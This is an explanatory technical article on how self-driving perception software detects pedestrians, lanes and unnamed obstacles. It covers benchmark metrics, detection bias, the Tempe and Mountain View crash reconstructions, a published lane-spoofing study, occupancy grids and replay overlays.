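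With no threshold, so that every candidate counted, a pedestrian detector called Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2 percent of the people. With thresholds of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, it missed 5.6, 8.1 and 10.8 percent. YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector not tuned for pedestrians, missed 5.5 percent with no threshold and 18.9, 27.5 and 51.3 percent with the same three thresholds. It had drawn an acceptable box around nearly all of the people, but the 0.75 threshold discarded the boxes for almost half of them. The same threshold can therefore affect two networks very differently, so a developer who replaces the network has to set the threshold again. The study compares only misses, so it does not show how many false detections each higher threshold removed.

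### One pedestrian in three frames

Tracking software links detections over time. It uses an object's last position and speed to predict where the object should be in the next frame, then gives a new detection near that spot the same identity number. The prediction matters most for fast objects. Moving pedestrians in nuScenes average 1.3 metres a second and moving cars 6.6, so in the half second between two labelled frames a pedestrian covers 65 centimetres and a car 3.3 metres. Without a prediction, the software could easily give a car's identity number to the car behind it.

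Suppose a pedestrian stands between parked cars 40 metres ahead, and the network gives her scores of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.30 in three successive frames. Without tracking, the software compares each score with the threshold separately.

A simple tracker can work with two thresholds. An object has to reach the main threshold to start a track, but after that any matching detection above, say, 0.20 keeps the track alive. Another kind of tracker adds up the evidence. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores, it calculates

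1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃),

which is the chance that at least one of the three detections is real, provided that the scores are true probabilities and the errors are independent. For this pedestrian the combined score is 0.35 after one frame, 0.64 after two and 0.75 after three.

| Threshold | Reported without tracking | Reported by the two-threshold tracker | Reported by the tracker that adds up evidence |
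|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | frames 1, 2 and 3 | frames 1, 2 and 3 | frames 1, 2 and 3 |
| 0.40 | frame 2 | frames 2 and 3 | frames 2 and 3 |
| 0.50 | never | never | frames 2 and 3 |

Tracking also makes phantoms last longer. A shadow that scores 0.35 in three consecutive frames reaches a combined score of 0.73 if the errors are treated as independent, but they aren't, because the network makes the same mistake about the same shadow in every frame. Some trackers therefore report an object only after it appears in two frames. At ten frames a second, a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres during the extra frame.

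The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the pedestrian is real, M the cost of ignoring a real one and F the cost of reacting to a phantom. Reacting is the better choice when p · M is larger than (1 − p) · F, which means when

p > F / (F + M).

At 40 metres the planner gets more frames before it has to brake hard, so its engineers might rate a failure to slow down as three times as bad as slowing for nothing, which gives a threshold of 0.25. On the driver's screen, a figure that flickers in and out is distracting, and a missing one does not change what the car does. If the screen's designers rate the two mistakes as equally bad, their threshold is 0.50. Without tracking, this car would slow down in all three frames for a person its screen never shows, and the driver might well think the car is faulty. The formula also works only if p is a real probability,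 which a raw confidence score often isn't.

### How nuScenes scores a detector

The benchmark tests every score threshold instead of choosing one. At each threshold it measures precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and recall, the share of real objects that the system reports. Suppose a scene has four pedestrians, and the detector reports, from highest score to lowest, two real pedestrians, a phantom and a third real pedestrian. It never finds the fourth. Precision is 100 percent until recall reaches 50 percent, and it is 75 percent when recall reaches 75 percent. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here about 0.69. The nuScenes version leaves out the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10 percent, because they are mostly noise.

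Caesar and colleagues matched detections to labelled objects by the distance between their centres, because the older rule, which required boxes to overlap, didn't work for cameras on small objects. Under that rule, the camera detectors of 2019 scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles, so nobody could rank them. The benchmark calculates average precision for each of the ten classes at four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres), and the mean of these 40 values is the mean average precision, or mAP.

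NDS combines mAP with the average errors in position (metres), size, heading (radians), speed (metres per second) and attribute for detections within 2 metres of a real object:

NDS = [5 · mAP + the sum of (1 − error) over the five errors] / 10.

Any error above 1 counts as 1. *CAM3DNet*, for example, had an mAP of 0.571 on the test set and errors of 0.46, 0.24, 0.35, 0.28 and 0.12. The five terms add up to 3.56, so its NDS is (2.85 + 3.56) / 10, or 0.641. Its heading error of 0.35 radians is about 20 degrees, the same as in the cyclist example.

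This formula does not account for where an object is in relation to the car's path. Missing a pedestrian who is stepping off the kerb in front of the car lowers the score as much as missing one who is walking away on the opposite pavement. Researchers have proposed measures that take the car's plan into account, but the main leaderboard does not use them. The 4-metre distance limit is also wider than a traffic lane, which is roughly 3.5 metres, so a detector can report a person in the lane as standing on the pavement and still get credit at that limit.

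*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* notes that the evaluation excludes labelled objects that returned no lidar or radar signal, so a distant person captured only by the cameras doesn't affect the score, whether detected or missed. The benchmark also reduces the 23 labelled kinds of object to ten classes. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all become "pedestrian", so a detector could miss children far more often than adults without this being visible in the score. Wheelchairs, pushchairs, animals, debris and ambulances are left out, mostly because there were too few examples.

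mAP also treats every frame separately. Ten pedestrians who each disappear for one frame cost as much as one pedestrian who is missing for ten frames in a row, although the long gap is far more dangerous. Caesar and colleagues added two measures for trackers to cover this, the time until an object is first detected and the longest gap afterwards. In their 2019 comparison, a tracker using the camera detector MonoDIS lost objects more often than two lidar-based ones but had the shortest gaps.

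### Which road users get missed

Distance has the largest measured effect on detection accuracy. *CAM3DNet* reports results by distance for five classes of vehicle on the nuScenes validation set, with an mAP of 56.7 within 20 metres, 32.8 between 20 and 35 metres, and 14.1 between 35 and 50 metres. The older StreamPETR scored 56.2, 34.6 and 13.1, so three years of improvements had changed little at long range. Much of the fall comes from errors in estimated depth, since a car placed 5 metres too far away exceeds all four of the benchmark's limits on position error. On the longer-range Argoverse 2, *CAM3DNet* reached an mAP of only 26.6, though that dataset also differs in other ways.

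The effect of an object's size on its detection score depends on the scoring rule. *MonoMIP* (2026) describes a single-camera detector that scored 12.4 for pedestrians and 6.0 for cyclists on the older KITTI dataset from Karlsruhe in Germany, while a version trained only on cars scored 21.7 for cars. KITTI requires a detection to overlap the true box by 70 percent for cars and 50 percent for people. The rule for people still allows a smaller error in distance, because a car can be misplaced by almost 80 centimetres along its length, but a pedestrian in a box 70 centimetres long by only 23. On nuScenes, which matches detections by the distance between centres, *CAM3DNet* averaged 53.7 on pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles and traffic cones, which is better than its average over all ten classes. Small objects are hard to place exactly, so the KITTI figures do not show that cameras mostly fail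 to notice them.

The type of lens also affects detection. *Exploring Surround-View Fisheye Camera 3D Object Detection* (2025) found that switching from ordinary to fisheye lenses reduced accuracy most for pedestrians and cyclists, possibly because the distortion leaves less detail in a small image of a person. Carmakers use very wide lenses like these for the area close to the car, where people on foot are most likely to be.

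Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured how hiding part of the body affects the detection of people. The eight detectors had an average miss rate of 22.5 percent at a threshold of 0.25. The miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher for people with a hidden ankle, knee or hip than for people with that joint visible. The difference was 12.2 points for wrists, elbows and shoulders and 4.7 for eyes, ears and nose. People with hidden ankles often have hidden knees as well, so the joints' effects overlap. The pattern is relevant to a common hazard, a person stepping out from behind a parked car with only the upper body in view.

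Posture had smaller effects. Detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people in a walking pose, and people seen from the side 3.0 percentage points more often than people facing the camera. A car's cameras usually see people crossing in front of it from the side. These differences hardly changed when the researchers looked only at people more than 110 pixels tall, so distance alone does not explain them.

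Several studies have found that pedestrian detectors perform worse on children than on adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found clearly worse performance on children, with a miss rate that Khoshkdahan and colleagues put at 1.3 to 1.4 times the rate for adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight newer detectors on four datasets and again found a significant bias against children. Height probably explains part of the difference. A 1.1-metre child covers about 40 percent of the image area of a 1.7-metre adult at the same distance, and parked cars hide more of the child.

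The evidence on skin tone is mixed. *Bias Behind the Wheel* found balanced results for light and dark skin overall. An earlier study that Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite found precision 2.8 percent lower for people with darker skin in low light. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested one detector on 1,000 general photographs for each step of a skin-tone scale, and darkened them artificially. The detector found a larger share of people with lighter skin, but its confidence did not differ significantly by skin tone. Its performance fell for every skin tone as the images got darker.

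Everyone is harder to detect at night. In the 2019 tests by Caesar and colleagues, two camera detectors had 55 and 58 percent lower mAP on night scenes than on the whole validation set, and a lidar detector had 36 percent lower mAP. These figures are rough because night scenes in nuScenes contain few objects and annotators had trouble labelling what they could barely see. *Bias Behind the Wheel* also found significant differences in detection between men and women at night. The studies of age and skin tone all used detectors that draw flat boxes on images. Cars on sale run other networks, which their makers could test by age or skin tone in the same way.

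### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 70 km/h with a human operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's recorded data to reconstruct the software's output about the woman in the seconds before impact. The car had eleven cameras but did not depend on them, since it also had a lidar on the roof and eight radars.

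| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (by radar) | none; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (by lidar, as are all later entries) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | changes several times between vehicle and other | changes between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
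| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly ahead |

Detecting an object means determining that something is there and where it is. Classifying it means identifying what kind of object it is, and predicting means estimating where it will be next. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, and tracked her until the crash. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would be in the car's way until 1.2 seconds before impact.

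The prediction failed because it depended on the object's class. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not use them to work out a direction. It treated an object classed as "other" as stationary, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane. Two positions a second apart would have shown that the object was moving across the road, whatever its class. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for people crossing away from a marked crossing.

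At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object on the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The planner was meant to check the hazard during that second while the operator took over, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. She had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel almost at the moment of the collision, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

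Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the woman 2.6 seconds before impact. It needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the system could brake, so a correct prediction at that point might have prevented the collision. Volvo simulated the car's built-in emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Assuming ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

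A display of the software's boxes would have shown an object at roughly the right place for more than five seconds. Only the changing label and predicted path would have revealed the problem. The lidar had measured the woman's position repeatedly, so adding sensors to a camera system does not remove this kind of failure. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even when braking can no longer prevent a collision.

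## How lanes and unnamed obstacles are found

A bounding box suits a van or a cyclist but not a lane, which may run for kilometres, split in two, or be only the gap between parked cars. A detector also has no box for an obstacle that matches none of its classes, such as a load that has fallen off a lorry. Perception software therefore has separate outputs for lanes and for these obstacles, usually computed from the same bird's-eye view grid that feeds the detector.

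### Pixels, curves and graphs

The simplest way to describe a lane is as a set of pixels, with a network labelling each pixel of the camera image as lane paint or something else. Distant paint covers few pixels. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a line 12 centimetres wide appears about 5 pixels wide at 30 metres and 1.4 at 100. American motorways use 3-metre dashes with 9-metre gaps, and a dash that starts 50 metres ahead covers only two rows of the image. The labels also don't show which dashes belong to the same line.

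A fitted curve solves that problem. The software groups the pixels into lines, moves them onto the ground and finds the curve that fits each line best, for example

x(z) = a + b · z + c · z² + d · z³,

where z is the distance ahead in metres and x is the line's distance to the right. The number a gives the line's position next to the car, b the angle between the line and the car's heading, and c and d the bend. Four numbers bridge the gaps between dashes, and a steering controller can use them directly. They become unreliable beyond the visible paint. If the paint is visible for 30 metres and an error in c puts the curve 10 centimetres off at that point, the curve is 90 centimetres off at 90 metres. The formula also gives only one x for each z, so a single curve cannot fork.

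A lane graph stores lanes as short pieces, each a row of points along the lane's centre, and records which piece leads to which. At the junction beyond the van, the car's lane A might lead straight on to lane B and left to lane C, while lane D carries oncoming traffic. A network can express this as a probability for each pair, say 0.96 for A to B, 0.91 for A to C and 0.03 for A to D. If it wrongly gave A to D 0.60, the planner might treat the oncoming lane as a possible route, even if a picture of the lanes showed every line in the right place.

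Tesla moved from the simpler descriptions to the graph. At AI Day 2022, its public engineering presentation, the company explained that early Autopilot labelled lanes in the camera image and could output only the car's own lane, the lanes beside it and some special cases for forks and merges. That was good enough for motorways but not for turns at city junctions.

### How a network produces a lane graph

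Many current networks that produce road lines follow the design of *MapTR* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2022). MapTR uses a grid that reaches 30 metres ahead and behind and 15 metres to each side. It has 50 slots, each for one possible road element represented by 20 points. Over six rounds, the network updates the points' positions using features from the grid and information from the other points. For each slot, it then outputs a class (lane divider, road edge or pedestrian crossing), a confidence score and the positions of the 20 points.

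Lines pose a training problem that boxes don't, because the same line can be described by several lists of points. The list for a lane divider can start at either end. A pedestrian crossing is a closed shape, so its list can start at any of the 20 points and run in either direction, which makes 40 correct lists. If the ground truth contained only one of them, training would penalise the network for producing any of the other 39. MapTR compares each output with all the equivalent lists and uses the closest to calculate the error.

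Liao and colleagues scored the result much as nuScenes scores boxes, except that they counted a line as correct if its average distance from the real one was within a limit of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres. The widest limit is generous, since a car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has only 80 centimetres to spare on each side. The longest-trained version they compared with other methods reached a mean average precision of 58.7.

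The scores are also less impressive than they look. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) found that more than 80 percent of the nuScenes validation and test samples were recorded within 5 metres of a training sample. A network can therefore do well by recognising the street and reproducing the lines it learned there. When the researchers split the data so that training and test locations did not overlap, some methods' scores fell by more than 45 points.

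MapTR outputs lines without the connections that would make them a graph. Another part of the network can add these by estimating, for every pair of lane pieces, whether the end of one meets the start of the other. STSU was an early design of this kind. Gong and colleagues describe it as a single network that estimates both the road's topology (which lanes connect) and the objects on it.

Tesla's 2022 lane network instead produced the graph one point at a time, the way a language model produces a sentence word by word. For each point, it chose a rough position on a coarse grid and refined it, then output the point's type, such as the start of a lane, a continuation or a fork. It also output the curve joining the point to an earlier one. Each new point depended on all the earlier ones, so the network could place a fork and then continue along each branch. Tesla now describes its driving network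 as end-to-end, so its cars may no longer use the lane network in this form.

### Lanes without paint

Many lanes have no visible paint for part of their length. Most junctions have none in the middle, and elsewhere the paint is worn, covered in snow or hidden by queuing cars. The training data still includes these lanes, because people have drawn them in or a map supplies them, so training penalises the network for leaving them out. The network therefore learns to use other cues, such as kerbs, parked cars, the path of the traffic ahead, or where the lane continues beyond the junction.

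Lane detection can go wrong when the cues fit two layouts equally well. Suppose the lane's centre is equally likely to be 2 metres to the left or 2 metres to the right. A network trained to minimise the average squared error will predict 0 metres, where there is no lane, because the expected squared error there is 4, against 8 for either real possibility. A network that gives a probability to each position on a grid, as Tesla's did, can keep both possibilities and choose one. It may choose the wrong one, but its prediction will still be a possible lane.

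The software represents an inferred lane line in the same format as one based on clear paint. Unless the developers add a separate estimate of uncertainty, later parts of the software cannot distinguish the two.

### Lanes from a stored map

A stored map can supply a lane that the cameras did not record. Waymo, for example, makes detailed maps of an area before it begins service there, with lanes, kerbs and signs in their measured positions. The software matches what the sensors detect against the map to find the car's position, then takes the lanes from the map. This matching has to be accurate. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, about the width of a lane, and a heading error of half a degree misplaces a lane 50 metres ahead by 44 centimetres.

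A coarse map stores facts such as the number of lanes and how they connect, but not exact positions, so a network that uses one still has to place the lanes from the images. Tesla added a coarse map to its lane network in August 2022. In the release notes for FSD Beta 10.69, Tesla claimed that this cut the error rate for lane topology by 44 percent compared with the previous model, and that the car drove more smoothly before the lanes and their connections came into view. Tesla did not give the error rate itself, so it is hard to know how much error remained.

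Maps go out of date, most obviously at roadworks. The software should rely on the cameras when cones have closed one of two lanes on the map, and on the map when snow covers the lane markings. It has to choose between them with no certain way to tell which is right, and carmakers publish little about how their software does this.

### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was driving south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot steering, when it left its lane and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the crash. The barrier stood between the car's lane and an exit on the left. A gore, the triangle of pavement that opens up where an exit leaves the road, led up to the barrier. It was 192 metres long, with painted lines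 along its edges and no markings inside.

The car's data log covers the last ten seconds before impact. According to CollisionWeek (2020), the car was following another vehicle at about 105 km/h, with its cruise control set to 121 km/h. Autopilot began steering left 5.9 seconds before impact, about 170 metres from the barrier, and detected no hands on the wheel. According to the NTSB account quoted in GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, the system had lost the lines of its own lane and began to follow lines that led left into the gore. About 3.5 seconds before impact, it again had a "high-confidence" line on the right, and the car was nearly centred between the gore's two painted edges.

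Those edges were real paint, and the software located them well enough to steer between them, but it wrongly treated the space between them as a lane. The gore was about 5.3 metres wide at the barrier. If it widened evenly, it was as wide as a normal American lane about 60 metres before the barrier, so the two lines may well have looked like a lane's. An overlay on the camera image would have shown both lines matching the paint. In a graph, this "lane" would have stood out because no lane led into it and it ended at a barrier, though a network can get connections wrong too.

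The NTSB attributed the steering error to the vision software's limited ability to stay in the correct lane. It thought the missing stripes inside the gore probably did not contribute. The probable cause also included the driver's overreliance on Autopilot and his distraction, most likely by a game on his phone.

The second failure was that the car did not detect the crash attenuator, a device in front of the barrier that crumples to absorb an impact. Tesla had not designed its collision avoidance systems to detect attenuators. The car's description of the road contained no obstacle in its path, so Autopilot sped up towards its set speed. The car gave no collision warning, did not brake, and hit the attenuator at 114 km/h. Another crash had wrecked the attenuator 11 days earlier, and the NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it.

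US regulators did not require cars to detect such objects. The NTSB asked NHTSA to include roadside safety hardware and the shapes of crossing vehicles in its collision avoidance tests. The Autopilot crashes that the NTSB had investigated earlier involved two semitrailers and a fire engine. All these objects are large, and semitrailers and fire engines are familiar, so a system can also fail on a familiar object seen from an unfamiliar side.

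### Small marks that made a lane

A year after the crash, Tencent's Keen Security Lab, a Chinese security research group, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), which included tests of lane detection on a Model S. The researchers first tried to make the software miss a real lane line. They succeeded only by altering the line so conspicuously that a driver would probably notice, and they found the system fairly robust to unusual markings in ordinary conditions.

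Making the software detect a lane line that wasn't there was easier. A few small marks on the road surface at a junction were enough, and the car steered towards the oncoming lane. The researchers pointed out that the software had steered by the detected lane alone, without checking whether it was meant for traffic in the other direction.

Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. An attentive driver can do that, and the test involved one car, one software version and a staged scene. Even so, the two results suggest that it is easier to create phantom lines than to make the detector miss real ones, probably because a lane detector has to cope with worn paint and so must accept weak evidence of a line.

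### The federal inquiry into signals, signs and lane markings

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) estimates that the investigation covers 2.88 million vehicles. The agency began with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 people injured and no deaths.

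In six reported crashes, an FSD car entered a junction on a red light, and at least some of these cars appeared to have stopped first. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

The lane reports describe two kinds of error. In 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports, the car entered or tried to enter lanes for oncoming traffic, for example during a turn or by crossing a double yellow line. In six complaints, four crash reports and one media report, it went straight on from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. The two counts overlap because some complaints allege both errors. A car can make the second error while centred between its lane lines, because the error concerns how the lane connects to the next one.

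None of this shows whether perception or planning was at fault. A car that turns from the wrong lane may have misread the arrow on the road, relied on an outdated map, or read everything correctly and planned badly. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla in December, asks for the data that would settle this. For every crash, it requests a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including how the system classified the signals and markings, whether the classification was right, whether it conflicted with the map, what the driver's screen showed and which lane the car planned to take. The letter also asks how FSD handles conflicts between its map and its sensors. By then the count had grown to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. These are mostly allegations, and calculating a rate would require the distance driven, which NHTSA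 also requested.

Tesla's answers were due in January 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved most of them to 23 February, after Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand at about 300 a day. Tesla already expected to ask for more time on the individual incidents. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, an overview from after mid-October 2026, lists the opening of the inquiry and no later step, so the inquiry still appears to be a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an NHTSA investigation. The agency's separate inquiry into FSD in poor visibility moved to the next stage in March 2026.

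### Occupancy grids

Suppose a lorry's trailer has tipped over and lies on its side across a motorway. The car's cameras record a white rectangle 13 metres long and 2.5 metres high, or perhaps the underside, with its axles and wheels. The detector was trained on trailers, but only upright ones. Its best candidate might score 0.2, below the threshold, and the planner would then receive data showing an empty road. Gong and colleagues list recognising objects outside the trained classes as one of the main open problems in perception.

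An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into small cubes and records whether something fills each one, whatever that thing is. *Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark built on nuScenes, uses cubes 40 centimetres wide. Its grid of 200 by 200 by 16 cubes reaches 40 metres ahead, behind and to each side, and is 6.4 metres high. The network builds features for these 640,000 cubes from the camera images, much as it does for the bird's-eye view but without discarding height. It then estimates whether each cube is occupied, and often by what. In 2022 Tesla presented a network of this kind that also estimated how the contents of each cube were moving.

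The side of the trailer that faces the car covers about 200 cells. If the network marks even half of them as occupied, they show that the car's path is blocked, and the planner can brake without identifying the object. Height also matters, because occupied cells 5 metres up may belong to a bridge. Identifying the object is still useful, because a drifting plastic bag fills cells just as a concrete block does, and braking hard for a bag on a motorway is dangerous.

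The network behind an occupancy grid doesn't need a class for the trailer, but it still learns from examples what filled space looks like. A camera-only network could therefore mistake an unfamiliar surface for open road, as van Dijk and de Croon's test network did with the pasted fridge. A plain white panel also has few details to match from one frame to the next.

### How the training labels are made

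No person could label 640,000 cells for every frame by hand, so developers compute the labels. With lidar, the procedure in *Occ3D* and similar datasets is roughly this:

1. Combine the laser points from the whole recording, shifting each scan by the distance the car has moved, so that a sparse set of points becomes a dense one.
2. Treat moving objects separately. The software cuts out the points inside each labelled box, combines them in the object's own frame and puts the result back where the object was at each moment. Otherwise a passing car would turn into a wall as long as its path.
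3. Mark the cells that contain points as occupied.
4. Follow each laser beam from the sensor to the point it hit, and mark the cells it crossed as free.
5. Mark all remaining cells as unobserved.

A lidar beam that hits the trailer at 30 metres shows that the space in front of the trailer is free and the cell at 30 metres is occupied, but it gives no information about the space behind. If the software labelled the cells behind the trailer as free, the network would learn that the road behind an obstacle is clear. *Occ3D* also works out which cells the cameras could have recorded in each frame, so that a network isn't penalised for missing something only the lidar could measure.

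The second step relies on boxes that people have drawn around moving objects, so a moving thing that nobody labelled, such as a dog, leaves a smear in the ground truth. Although the method is meant to find unnamed obstacles, it therefore works best on those that stay still.

Developers without lidar can reconstruct the scene from video, using the car's motion to calculate distances. The software can also adjust a 3D model of the street until images rendered from it match the recorded ones. Reconstruction works with the cameras already on customers' cars, but it does badly on moving objects, reflections and blank surfaces. A white trailer is therefore hard to reconstruct accurately as ground truth, as well as hard for the network to detect.

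### How well cameras fill the grid

Tian and colleagues compared camera-only networks on their benchmark, including a version of BEVFormer and their own CTF-Occ. They scored the networks on each class with the overlap score that Philion and Fidler used, counted in 3D cells.

| Class | BEVFormer | CTF-Occ |
|---|---|---|
| Drivable surface | 55.4 | 53.3 |
| Car | 42.4 | 42.2 |
| Trailer | 22.4 | 23.0 |
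| Pedestrian | 21.8 | 22.7 |
| Bicycle | 17.9 | 20.6 |
| Objects outside the named classes | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| Mean of all 17 classes | 26.9 | 28.5 |

The worst result in the table is for unnamed obstacles, the objects that make occupancy grids attractive. This result overstates the danger, because a network that fills the right cells but labels a fallen load a barrier scores nothing for that load, although a car would still brake. The better test of safety is whether the network marked the cells as filled, whatever label it gave them.

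Scores have since risen a lot. FB-OCC, which won a 2023 competition on the same benchmark, reached a mean of 54.2 with a very large image network. Some of the rise comes from training only on cells that the cameras could have recorded. In *Fully Sparse 3D Occupancy Prediction* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that this lets networks draw surfaces too thick, because the cells behind a surface aren't scored. They proposed instead sending simulated laser beams through the predicted grid and checking whether each beam stops on an object of the right class, within 1, 2 or 4 metres of the right distance. By this measure their network, SparseOcc, scored 34.0 at 17 frames a second.

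Thin objects score badly because a small error in position can leave no overlap between the predicted object and the real one. If the network places a trailer 4 metres deep one 40-centimetre cell too far away, the predicted and real trailers share nine of the 11 cells they cover together, so the score is 9/11, or 82 percent. A signpost one cell deep with the same error scores zero. The consequences on the road differ much less, since the car can still avoid a signpost that is 40 centimetres out of place. Missing the signpost entirely is more serious, but it also scores zero.

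Position errors grow with distance here too. With the example camera, one row of pixels at 40 metres already spans more than two grid cells. Benchmarks that stop at 40 metres miss most of this error, and that range is too short for a motorway. A car at 110 km/h that reacts within half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 82 metres to stop. If the trailer first appears in the grid at 40 metres, the car hits it at 87 km/h.

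Space hidden from the cameras is the hardest case because they record nothing there. Most published networks still output a value for every cell, including hidden ones, and the label "unobserved" exists only in the training data. A planner that treats a low value behind the parked van as free road is relying on a guess. The software can calculate from the cameras' positions which cells the van hides, and a cautious planner would slow down in case a cyclist comes out of them.

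## Pictures drawn from the system's outputs

The easiest way to check a list of boxes, a lane graph or an occupancy grid against the street is to draw it on the video the cameras recorded at the same moment. Companies show such videos in presentations, and much of what outsiders have published about the inner state of Tesla's software takes this form too.

### From a row of numbers to a drawn box

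An overlay is a decoded output of the perception software, projected back onto the camera image with the same calibration that the software used to interpret the image. For one camera, drawing the detected objects takes four steps:

1. Decode the network's output into 3D boxes and discard those that score below a chosen threshold.
2. Calculate where the eight corners of each box lie around the car.
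3. Use the camera's calibration and the pinhole formulas, x = f · X / Z and y = f · Y / Z, to find the pixel on which each corner falls.
4. Join the eight points.

Suppose the delivery van 30 metres ahead has a rear face 2 metres wide and 2.4 metres high. If the camera's focal length is 1,200 pixels, the program draws a rectangle 80 pixels wide and 96 high around the van's rear doors. It uses the same steps to draw lane lines, which it treats as rows of points, and occupied cells, which it treats as small cubes.

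When the system's boxes are drawn over the camera photograph, viewers can quickly spot errors by comparing the two, such as a cyclist without a box or a box around a shadow. But a child hidden behind a van appears in neither the boxes nor the photograph, so the overlay looks complete.

The drawing program uses its own threshold in step 1, which may differ from the planner's, so an overlay can leave out a pedestrian the car is slowing down for. If the drawing program's threshold is very low, the overlay covers the street in boxes that the car ignores.

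### Errors that leave the overlay looking right

A camera image does not determine distance, so a van placed 10 percent too far away and made 10 percent too big (33 metres away, 2.2 metres wide and 2.64 metres high) produces the same 80-by-96-pixel rectangle as one with the correct distance and size. The misplaced van's wheels would be 14 centimetres below the road, but the overlay would not show that.

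A trained detector has learned roughly how big vans are, so its errors are more often in a box's position than in its size. At 30 metres, placing the van 3 metres too far away shrinks its rectangle from 80 pixels wide to 73, which an attentive viewer might notice. At 100 metres, placing it 6 metres too far away shrinks the rectangle from 24 pixels wide to a little under 23, which nobody would notice. Many overlays use flat boxes from an ordinary image detector, which show no distance unless the program prints it as a number.

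Calibration errors cancel out when the overlay is drawn on the same camera's image. Suppose a knock has tilted the front camera down by 0.1 degrees and the software still uses the old calibration. It would misplace a car 100 metres ahead by about 12 metres when using the ground formula. To draw the overlay, it converts the wrong position back into pixels with the same wrong calibration, so the box still lands on the car. Engineers can catch this by drawing one sensor's data on another sensor's image. Lidar points from a lamp post should fall on the lamp post in the photograph. If they don't, the calibration of the camera or the lidar is off.

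A correct detection can look wrong if the program draws it on a later frame. In a tenth of a second, a cyclist crossing 10 metres ahead at 5 metres a second moves half a metre, so the box appears 60 pixels behind the cyclist.

### The view from above

Engineers therefore also draw the boxes on a plan of the ground, together with the lidar points and, in another colour, the ground truth. At 10 pixels to the metre, the 6-metre error that changed the overlay by about a pixel becomes a gap of 60 pixels, longer than the car. Wrong headings, streaks and doubled objects are also easier to spot on the plan.

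The plan leaves out height, so a sign above the road can look like an obstacle on it. It also can't show an engineer that a "pedestrian" is a poster. The photograph makes this obvious, so the two views work best side by side. A reference made from lidar includes only objects the lidar measured, and at long range the lidar returns only a few points from a person. On a car without lidar, the reference usually comes from the cameras' later frames and has the same gaps as they do.

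### Replay and comparison between versions

In a replay, engineers run recorded camera images through the software again. If a car braked hard for no visible reason, an engineer can pause the replay at that moment and check the drawings of the system's outputs. A box drawn around a shadow suggests a fault in perception. If the boxes are right but another road user's predicted path wrongly swings into the car's lane, the fault is in prediction. If both are right, the fault is probably in the planner. This method only works if the planner uses the outputs shown in the drawings, which is less certain in end-to-end networks.

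Replay also lets engineers run the same recordings through two versions of the software. Without ground truth, a program can't tell which version is right, but it can find the frames where they disagree, so people need to look only at those. Totals can hide new misses. Suppose the old version misses a pedestrian in 200 of 10,000 clips and the new one in 150. The new version may have found 80 people the old one missed, but missed 30 that the old one found. Those 30 clips deserve the most attention, because drivers may have come to rely on the old behaviour.

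A recording does not change in response to the new software's decisions, though. If the new version braked at 3 metres per second squared where the old one kept its speed, the car would be 6 metres behind its recorded position after two seconds, and every later frame would show a view the car would not have had. Replay is therefore a better test of perception than of driving, which engineers need to test in a simulator or on a road.

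### Overlays made by outsiders

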